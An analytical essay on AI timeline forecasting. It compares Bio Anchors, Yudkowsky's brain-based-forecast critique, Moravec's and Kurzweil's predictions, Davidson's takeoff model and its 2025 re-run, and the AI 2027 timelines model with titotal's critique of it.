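This was a very good description of how developers went on to build their best systems. They scaled up models that predict text and code, then trained them further by rewarding successful answers and let them reason at length before replying. Programming became one of the models' main uses. As Tadepalli notes, AI companies now report that these systems speed up the companies' own research. People still take part in that research, however, and no rapid succession of self-trained models had occurred by 2025.

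The exercise was less successful as a search for the flaw in the forecast. Cotra's list left out faster algorithmic progress, although her own report named it as the part she had studied least. The date in Kokotajlo's question may explain the omission. To close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025, effective compute would have had to grow about 250-fold a year. No believable error in the trends could produce that, so she had to look for reasons why the gap itself was smaller, such as a smaller model or a shorter horizon. If Kokotajlo had asked her to explain an arrival in 2035, growth of about sixfold a year would have been enough, and a mistake about algorithmic progress would have been an obvious explanation to consider.

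## The objection that brain-based forecasts never work

For more than forty years before Cotra wrote her report, people had compared computers with brains to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the earlier attempts had failed and that hers would too. Part of his case is an outside-view argument based on the record of earlier forecasts. He also criticizes the structure of her forecast, which would matter even if nobody had tried the method before.

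### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations researchers understood best. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reasoned that a retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at about a thirtieth of that speed.

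Moravec had been making such estimates since the early 1970s, and he described how they changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The table adds the dates from his book *Mind Children* (1988).

| Made in | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
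| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

The 1988 supercomputer forecast held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $6 million, well below the predicted price and well ahead of the predicted date.

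Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, and it did not arrive by then. But readers who went back to *Mind Children* (1988) objected that 2010 was only its date for a supercomputer with the computing power of a human brain. Moravec expected machines to equal humans within forty years, or by about 2028, and in *Robot* (1998) he moved that date back twelve years to 2040. Neither date has passed, so his forecast for AI itself has not yet failed.

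Moravec expected a delay between the first sufficient hardware and human-level AI because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only once their hardware cost about $1,000. He also believed that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he attributed the field's slow decades to research budgets that shrank as fast as computing became cheaper, so the machines that AI researchers used hardly improved.

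The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a larger figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and in 2001 expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. According to a 2004 blog note, *Ray Kurzweil*, he expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of the whole human race in 2049. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his later argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations a second. The world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, adding 10²⁶ computations a second, about as much as all living human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, the yearly addition would be a billion times larger, and he placed the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything a person can.

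Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with the progress of hardware or measured it in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

### The cost of finding the program

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and finding one can take far more computation than running it. In modern AI, most of that search is training. A machine performing 10¹³ operations a second, which Moravec expected before 2010, would have needed about 300 years to train GPT-3 and more than 60,000 to train GPT-4.

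Moravec's method left out the computation needed for training because a later paradigm shift created most of that need. Yudkowsky explains why this omission, which looks obvious now, did not look obvious in 1988. At that time, programmers wrote a chess program by hand and ran it. Researchers could not train neural networks more than a few layers deep, and nobody expected to spend millions of times as much computation on training as on use.

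By 1998 Moravec had partly noticed it. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer matched his estimate for the brain, the factory computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, which is between the amounts of computation used to train GPT-3 and GPT-4. But he still based his forecast date on the price of the robot's computer.

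### What the failures prove

Besides Moravec and Kurzweil, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes someone on the internet who, in about 2006, added up the computation in all the brains that evolution had produced, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky also included his own mistaken forecast from 1999, when he was about 19, that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He added Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always predict strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, exactly thirty years ahead.

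This list is short, and some of its forecasts can't be judged yet because, at the end of 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 hasn't arrived and Moravec's forty years haven't passed. According to Astral Codex Ten, current estimates for AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so either forecast may turn out to be more accurate than Cotra's.

Platt's law has some support. Readers who checked it against a collection of past predictions found that those made since 1994 had a median of about 35 years ahead. But a forecaster who habitually answers "thirty years" can still be right. Anyone who gave that answer in 2000 named 2030, which now looks like a good guess. The law is better evidence that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable than that their forecasts are wrong. Cotra's report tried to counter that suspicion, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, by showing that her method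 would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that critics who call a method a failure should say which alternative did better. He thought brain-based forecasts had done fairly well compared with the alternatives. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in a reply that December. The usual alternative in 1988 was to assume that human-level AI was far off and ignore it. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and by that standard even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for its time.

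Yudkowsky wrote that past failures justify scepticism about a new argument, but that a good argument can overcome it. He counted the failures against Cotra because he believed she had repeated the mistake behind them, so his outside-view argument depends on his structural one.

### Three factors, and only one graph

Yudkowsky argued that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He illustrated the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the minimum IQ today.

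Cotra's model contained all three factors. She represented growing knowledge as algorithmic progress and used the anchors to estimate the requirement. The dispute is over whether the brain provides any useful evidence about that requirement.

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while human research had grown by only a few. He argued that more computing power also produces knowledge, because researchers can run more experiments and develop methods that work only on a large scale. If so, the graph of computing power carries information about the other two factors. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant amount of research still adds to knowledge every year, so slow growth in research effort is no reason to leave it out. Gundlach and colleagues later found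 that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, which gives Shulman's view some support.

Yudkowsky drew an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that brains and chips must use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they don't know the details.

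Karnofsky answered that he would take energy seriously too if it behaved as computation did, with AI improving steadily as it used more power, showing insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and beginning to see and recognise speech as it approached a brain's. This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison proves too much, because it identifies evidence that supports the computation comparison but not the energy one. More computation has also continued to produce better AI since 2020, but that shows only that computation matters, not that the amount in a brain, or any multiple of it, is the amount AGI needs.

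### Cheaper methods before 2050

The argument that bears most directly on Cotra's date is that researchers will find cheaper methods before the expensive one becomes affordable, because knowledge accumulates and developers look for the cheapest route. Yudkowsky could not say what the next method would be, but he thought three decades was long enough for some big shifts. His example of past change was the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models, because there was then no standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more computation.

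Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become more efficient at a certain rate, and Yudkowsky tested that rate on the past. He calculated that, at that rate, the methods of 2021 would be only about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006. If so, a programmer using only 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. A programmer using only methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice as much computation. He found both conclusions unbelievable.

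In the comments, Cotra explained that her definition gave a good team several years and a large budget to find the best use of the older methods. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. Christiano described chess experiments that suggest why the two sides saw the record so differently. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. But the old programs could not reach the 2015 level of play however much computation they had, so measured that way, software improved far more.

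Later evidence favours Yudkowsky, since Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage for transformers far larger than twofold, even in small training runs. His test was an inside-view check that identified the parameter behind most of Cotra's error. He could have used it to estimate a faster rate, but he took it as one more reason to reject the model.

### An upper limit or a best guess

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra's report did not make. The report estimated when developers could afford to train a brain-sized network, but did not claim that they would build transformative AI that way. Karnofsky therefore read the date as a soft upper limit, meaning that transformative AI would probably arrive by then but might not. On this reading, the forecast could still hold if developers used new methods instead.

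The dialogue had already considered this reply. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works, which he doubted. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy responded that Yudkowsky can fairly call the date too late if the route works, since the date is then an upper limit, but that if the route fails, he has no basis for saying whether the date is too early or too late. Yudkowsky conceded that this was partly fair. He separated his claim that biology provides very little evidence about the date from his own view, which was not based on biology, that AGI would probably come well before 2050.

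Karnofsky described the report's reasoning correctly, but Cotra treated the date as a rough central estimate, not a limit. That relied on her judgment that methods needing less computation and possible delays, neither of which she had measured, would about cancel out. Yudkowsky had good reason to object, since he thought such estimates tend predictably to overstate the computation required.

His doubt about the expensive route has held up less well. Systems descended from GPT have gone well beyond GPT-4, much further than he expected the design to go. Nobody has run the exact experiment, because developers have changed how they train these systems and nobody has trained a network as large as Cotra's calculation requires.

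### Whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift

In 2026 Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened, and blamed one wrong growth rate instead. He found only one relevant break in the trends since Cotra's report. In 2024, the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow faster as developers introduced reasoning models, which rely on test-time compute. He considered this break too small to count. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replied that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because it altered how much ability developers got from a given amount of training. Its author admitted that it felt less like a paradigm shift than the move to transformers had.

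The two mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how large or strange a change must be for the term to apply. Alexander has to reserve it for advances that forecasters cannot express as a multiple of computation. He compares the shift he thought Yudkowsky was predicting to the aeroplane, which was impossible to build in 1900 but possible in 1920. One difficulty with this standard is that people can describe almost any advance as a multiple afterwards. Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody in 2040 would claim everything had happened on trend, even though they could not have said beforehand which trend. Alexander has a fair defence, since he is using the measure that Cotra chose in 2020.

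The LessWrong reply has to count any change in what a given amount of training can achieve as a paradigm shift. Paradigm shifts are common by that standard, so a prediction that one will come before 2050 is safe but gives little information about the date.

A comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives a rough upper bound on the effect of reasoning models. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations increased it a hundredfold. If reasoning made up the whole difference, it was worth a factor of 40. That is 1.6 of the 12 orders of magnitude in the simplified example of Cotra's forecast, or about three years of growth at the rate she expected. Three years is an overestimate, because ordinary improvements between the two models also contributed. By comparison, correcting the growth rates moved the date in that example by ten years. Another LessWrong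 reader added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can push it.

Yudkowsky's standard in 2021 for calling Cotra's calculations obsolete was lower than Alexander's. He wrote that "even a relatively small paradigm shift" would be enough if it cut costs much faster than by half every two years. His example was a working version of mixture-of-experts, which splits a network into parts and trains it piece by piece. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, which halves the computation required about every seven and a half months. By that standard the calculations did become obsolete, with or without reasoning models. The wrong parameter that Alexander identified and the small shifts that Yudkowsky described are largely the same thing.

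They still disagree about whether the model was worth repairing. Replacing one growth rate brought the forecast close to what people now expect, which supports Alexander, because that change would not have helped if a paradigm shift had made effective compute a poor guide to progress. The support is provisional, since nobody has yet built transformative AI and current expectations may also be wrong.

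Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning about the date is sound. AI could arrive before 2050 because deep learning succeeds quickly, or because it is slow and researchers find something better in the meantime. Suppose deep learning has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and a new method has a 30% chance if deep learning doesn't. The chance of AI by 2050 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, so a forecaster who considers only deep learning will expect AI too late.

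Deep learning has advanced quickly, which Yudkowsky considered less likely. He was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late and that she underestimated how fast methods would improve. But he also expected the GPT design to stop producing gains, and a forecaster who relied on that expectation would have failed to predict most of the progress since 2021.

### What Open Philanthropy should have learned

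In later exchanges on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said his critique was clearly correct in retrospect and had had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He blamed the organisation more than Cotra, because it had chosen whose opinions to pay for and promote. He wrote that he would not have minded if Open Philanthropy had labelled the report obviously wrong but possibly useful to someone later. Another comment argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report full of equations from a sincere author and somehow get a conclusion that doesn't shock it.

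Kokotajlo cited his own experience as evidence that the report had been useful. He had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the parameters he disagreed with and reached a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people were choosing the answer by intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Bio Anchors does have this weakness, but it is more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, because it lets two people find the number they disagree about.

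Other participants defended Open Philanthropy. Many people around it had expected AI even later than Cotra did, but according to the report, some of her advisers expected it sooner. She soon moved her median earlier. One participant disputed Yudkowsky's description of his position as "I don't know". Yudkowsky had made a public bet about 2030 and a remark that implied a date around 2028, so if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, his implied forecast may be worse than Cotra's stated one.

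In 2021, Open Philanthropy could have acted on two of Yudkowsky's points without knowing who would prove right. His test against AlphaGo and GPT-2 was a reason to fund research on algorithmic progress. He also advised people to adopt plans that would work with two years' warning or less, because experts have often thought an invention was decades away shortly before it appeared. A funder could follow that advice and still keep 2050 as its median, because Cotra's distribution gave some probability to much earlier dates.

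## Davidson's takeoff model, run again with newer data

Bio Anchors projected spending, hardware and algorithmic progress as trends that would continue regardless of what AI could do in the meantime. Tom Davidson expected AI to do parts of AI research long before it could do all of it, which would speed up those trends. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built this feedback into a new model. With the same assumptions about how much computation AGI would need, the new model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors.

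Re-running the model in 2025 with newer figures moved its predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. A judgment about what AI could already do caused more of that shift than new measurements did.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson measured AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could "readily" do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily do a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year. In this model, AGI is AI that can readily do practically all of these tasks as well as a professional. Takeoff is the period in which the share rises from 20% to 100%.

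The length of takeoff depends on how much harder it is to build AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson measured this gap as a ratio of effective training compute. His best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two improvements of that size might cover the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so by a very speculative extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would add about 120. Matching that in AI might take only one or two orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson pointed out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that the brain comparison treats intelligence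 as a single scale. If AI is far better at some tasks than at others, it could automate the first 20% early and still need much more compute to automate the rest.

Davidson estimated that with human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so it would take eight years to grow by four orders. A more careful simulation raised the estimate to 12 years. Adding AI's contribution to research and to the wider economy cut it to five.

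If AI automates a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would raise output further, until it was limited by the tasks that only people can do. Davidson's best guess for that limit was 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks would therefore make research between two and eight times as productive.

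Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6% of the economy's tasks, and would then increase spending much faster. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) notes that this was still speculation when the report came out.

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference between his forecast and Cotra's to help from early AI systems, and about two to faster growth in spending. He kept her slow rate of algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, although most measurements he knew of put the doubling time at one to two years. He called this choice conservative and wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

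### Two changes to the inputs

The 2025 re-run is almost certainly the "report card" that Scott Alexander credits to John Crox on Astral Codex Ten. The author's first name, the year, the use of Epoch AI's data and the final date all match, though the growth rates differ a little from those Alexander gives. In the re-run, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the default settings of Davidson's interactive model.

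Crox first entered the measured growth of effective compute, which was 12 times a year because training computation was growing four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. This moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Even this step involved some interpretation, because Davidson's model has no setting for algorithmic progress. It calculates progress from research effort, using Davidson's estimate that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency 1.25 times. To reproduce a yearly tripling of efficiency, Crox had to assume that effort grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. If research is instead more productive than Davidson thought, the same past progress implies stronger feedback once AI does the research.

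The new figures also undercut the idea of a "wake-up", when AI becomes capable enough to make investors speed up. Davidson had expected the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run to grow by 55% a year before the wake-up and 110% a year after it. Crox set both rates to 150% to match the growth in spending. Investors had already passed the post-wake-up rate, although Crox estimated that AI was still far below the level that was supposed to trigger the wake-up.

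Crox's other change was to the effective compute required for full automation, which Davidson had set at 10³⁶ FLOP. Crox worked upwards from existing systems, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. He calculated a figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 from its published size and training data, and inferred the size of OpenAI's o1 from its price. He judged that systems of this kind could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

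Davidson's best guess was that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take six orders of magnitude more compute, two to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%. Crox's result implies that systems automating 2.5% of tasks had covered about 0.7 of those six orders of magnitude, leaving 5.3. Multiplying 10²⁷ FLOP by 10⁵·³ gives roughly 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 1/5,000 of Davidson's requirement.

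| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox attributed about half of the shift to faster growth. That is roughly right if faster growth is applied first, since it then brings the date forward by a little over five years and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. If the lower requirement is applied first, it accounts for eight years and faster growth for between three and four. In both cases the lower requirement, which is a judgment, moved the date further than the measured growth did.

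The figure of 2030 is the approximate average of three scenarios. Crox doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending at the same pace, so he slowed the growth of computing and research in two of them. The central scenario reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one, which had no slowdown, in 2026, and the conservative one in 2035. The average is later than the central date only because of the conservative scenario. He calculated all three scenarios in a spreadsheet that left out AI's help with research until the last year before full automation, so the main feedback in Davidson's model has little effect on these dates.

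### How far the judgment could be off

Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and none of the following evidence measures a share of tasks. METR had found that the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering tasks as human experts given roughly four hours, though people pulled ahead with more time. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected programming to drive the automation of their work in the near term. Crox also reasoned that if AI did 1% of the work, a researcher earning $500,000 a year might pay about $500 a month for it, which seemed believable.

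The exact share matters less than the length of the scale. Raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude, or roughly a year's growth at the measured rate. No measurement supports the scale's six orders of magnitude, and Davidson expected the stretch from 1% to 20% to be at least as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%. That would make the scale eight orders of magnitude long and Crox's requirement about a hundred times higher, adding nearly two years even if effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year.

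In the original model, the same correction makes AGI arrive a little over two years earlier. That model fixes the requirement for full automation, so a longer scale means that less capable systems start helping sooner. The re-run instead fixes the position of today's systems, so a longer scale moves the requirement further away. Growth data can't show which of the two should be fixed.

### What is built into the structure

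A critic who read the model's code found a related problem. If someone thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson estimated, but keeps his estimate for the first 20% of tasks, early automation should arrive at about the same time as before. In the model, however, AI reaches 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner.

The cause is the formula Davidson used to fill in the levels between the points he had estimated. It takes the seventh root of the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation, and sets the requirement for 5% at 9.5 of those steps below the requirement for 100%. When 100% automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 10⁴, each step is 4/7 of an order of magnitude, which puts 5% automation at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. When 100% requires 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap is 10⁷, each step is a full order of magnitude, which puts 5% at 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP.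 As a result, making the hardest tasks harder lowered the compute required for the easiest ones by a factor of about 12.

The critic rewrote the formula so that the levels below 20% no longer depended on the gap above it, then tested a case in which AI able to do 20% of tasks needs only a clever trick, such as a better way of reasoning step by step, to do the rest. In this case, the original model brings AGI forward by a little over a year, and the rewritten one by 3.4 years. Davidson reasonably defended his version by arguing that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above 20%, they probably do below it too. But a user who changes only the inputs would never learn that this choice of formula affects the date by two years.

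The critic also disputed one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. In Davidson's simulations, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, because useful AI arrives later and has less time to help. This carries over to the real world only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't also change the model's other inputs. If takeoff is slow because some tasks are hard to automate, AI would probably also be a poorer substitute for human researchers. When the critic changed those inputs together, AGI came later.

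Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect later dates. The model can represent two of them. Kannegieter expected automation to raise economic growth less than Davidson assumed, which would leave less money for research. He also thought that many researchers working at once would duplicate more of each other's work. A much higher penalty for duplication moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo got a delay of only two or three years with other settings. He also questioned whether using AI is comparable to adding researchers, arguing that AI that writes a researcher's code makes that researcher faster without adding another person.

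The other three grounds concern things the model leaves out. Its equations don't include training data, but AI-generated text may degrade the data on the web, and copyright suits may put much of the rest off limits. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by 20 months. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030, so the expected delay is about six months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

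His most basic objection was that the algorithms of 2020 lacked common sense, the ability to apply a general idea to an unfamiliar case, and that no amount of computation would supply it. If he was right, progress would pause until someone made a breakthrough. Later systems' abilities weaken this argument, but they don't show whether the algorithms of 2020 would have been enough, because those systems also rely on newer training methods.

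### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

Some of what Crox's scenarios described for the end of each year can now be compared with events. He expected a leading system of 2025 to use about ten times GPT-4's training computation. Grok 4 used more than that, and GPT-5 used much less. He also thought Anthropic would probably reach the third of its safety levels, which is for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with that level's protections, saying it could not rule out that the model needed them.

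Spending has exceeded Davidson's expectations. He imagined that companies would train the best systems of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's total is not directly comparable with Davidson's figure, because most of a company's computing goes to experiments and to serving customers. Crox wrote in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI's compute costs for 2024 came to $7 billion. Davidson's model tracks the largest training run, which has become a small part of the computing that AI companies buy.

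In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026 and was trusted to write strong first drafts of academic papers. In the aggressive scenario, it could automate everything by then. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. That result counts heavily against the aggressive scenario but is compatible with the central one, in which people still refine the drafts.

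The 20% is very hard to check. Davidson acknowledged that the share of tasks AI can do is difficult to measure, and his definition includes tasks that AI could take on only after a year of adjustments. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI's improvement of itself had "barely begun to have effects". The re-run doesn't contradict him, because it shows research speeding up sharply only in 2028, when AI does more than 80% of the research, so the main test of the feedback that Davidson added to Bio Anchors is still to come.

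## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

The forecast behind AI 2027 used the feedback in Davidson's model, but started from measurements of what AI could already do instead of an estimate of the computation required. AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over a leading company's programming in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks.

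The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the programming milestone, but their median estimates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give the reasoning behind these dates in *Timelines Forecast*, which also includes estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. A company that had one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include building and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth running. A superhuman coder therefore falls short of AGI, but Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast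 with one.

### Extending METR's trend

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. The 80% horizon, which uses an 80% success rate instead, was about a fifth as long in METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecast started from that figure.

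METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 they had doubled every 3.5 months, but that figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2.5 and 9 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its human testers were not the best experts, so he raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes ten doublings, or 45 months.

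The model then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI internally than they release. Finally, it shortened the estimated time to account for AI's help with research.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Lifland gave only a 45% chance to doublings of constant length. He gave another 45% to doublings that get shorter, and 10% to doublings that get longer. In the case of shortening, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

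T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n becomes, the total stays below 10T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, which run out around December 2028. Solving for the horizon H after t months, with a starting horizon H₀ and each doubling shorter by a fraction α, gives

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, k is about 6.6. As t approaches T/α, the term in brackets approaches zero, and H grows without limit.

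| Months after March 2025 | Horizon if each doubling is 10% shorter | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 work years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 work years | 160 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

The two curves are almost indistinguishable after a year, but after three years they differ by a factor of more than 150. These figures leave out AI's help with research, which would make both curves steeper.

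### From a benchmark to a real job

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. People given eight hours typically scored 0.66 on the tasks used, and the best AI result was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

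| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

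The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. After allowing for faster research, this method gave median dates of December 2028, 2027 and 2032. FutureSearch used the same structure but got a much later date because its guesses differed, mainly about how AI would cope without clear feedback.

### What titotal found

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The physicist read the roughly 300 lines of code as well as the written account, and objected to the model's structure more than to its numbers.

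The forecast gave about 40% probability to the curve with shrinking doubling times, and titotal found little to justify it. The forecast included the argument that companies had been releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress between releases look faster than it was, which weakens the case for acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another argument was that an AI able to do a week's work needs few extra skills to do a year's. titotal doubted this because the web has many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. METR's trend has recently sped up, but this might be a new constant rate or a single jump, and neither would imply that doubling times keep shrinking.

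The date the curve predicts also hardly depends on AI's current time horizon. The latest possible date is T/α months away, whatever the starting horizon. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes makes the horizon 60 billion times shorter, but on the curve with shrinking doubling times it delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full model, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

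The value of α does matter, but the original model fixed it at 10% in every run. At 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, compared with 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. The simulation varied nearly everything else, but by fixing α it left out much of the uncertainty about this curve.

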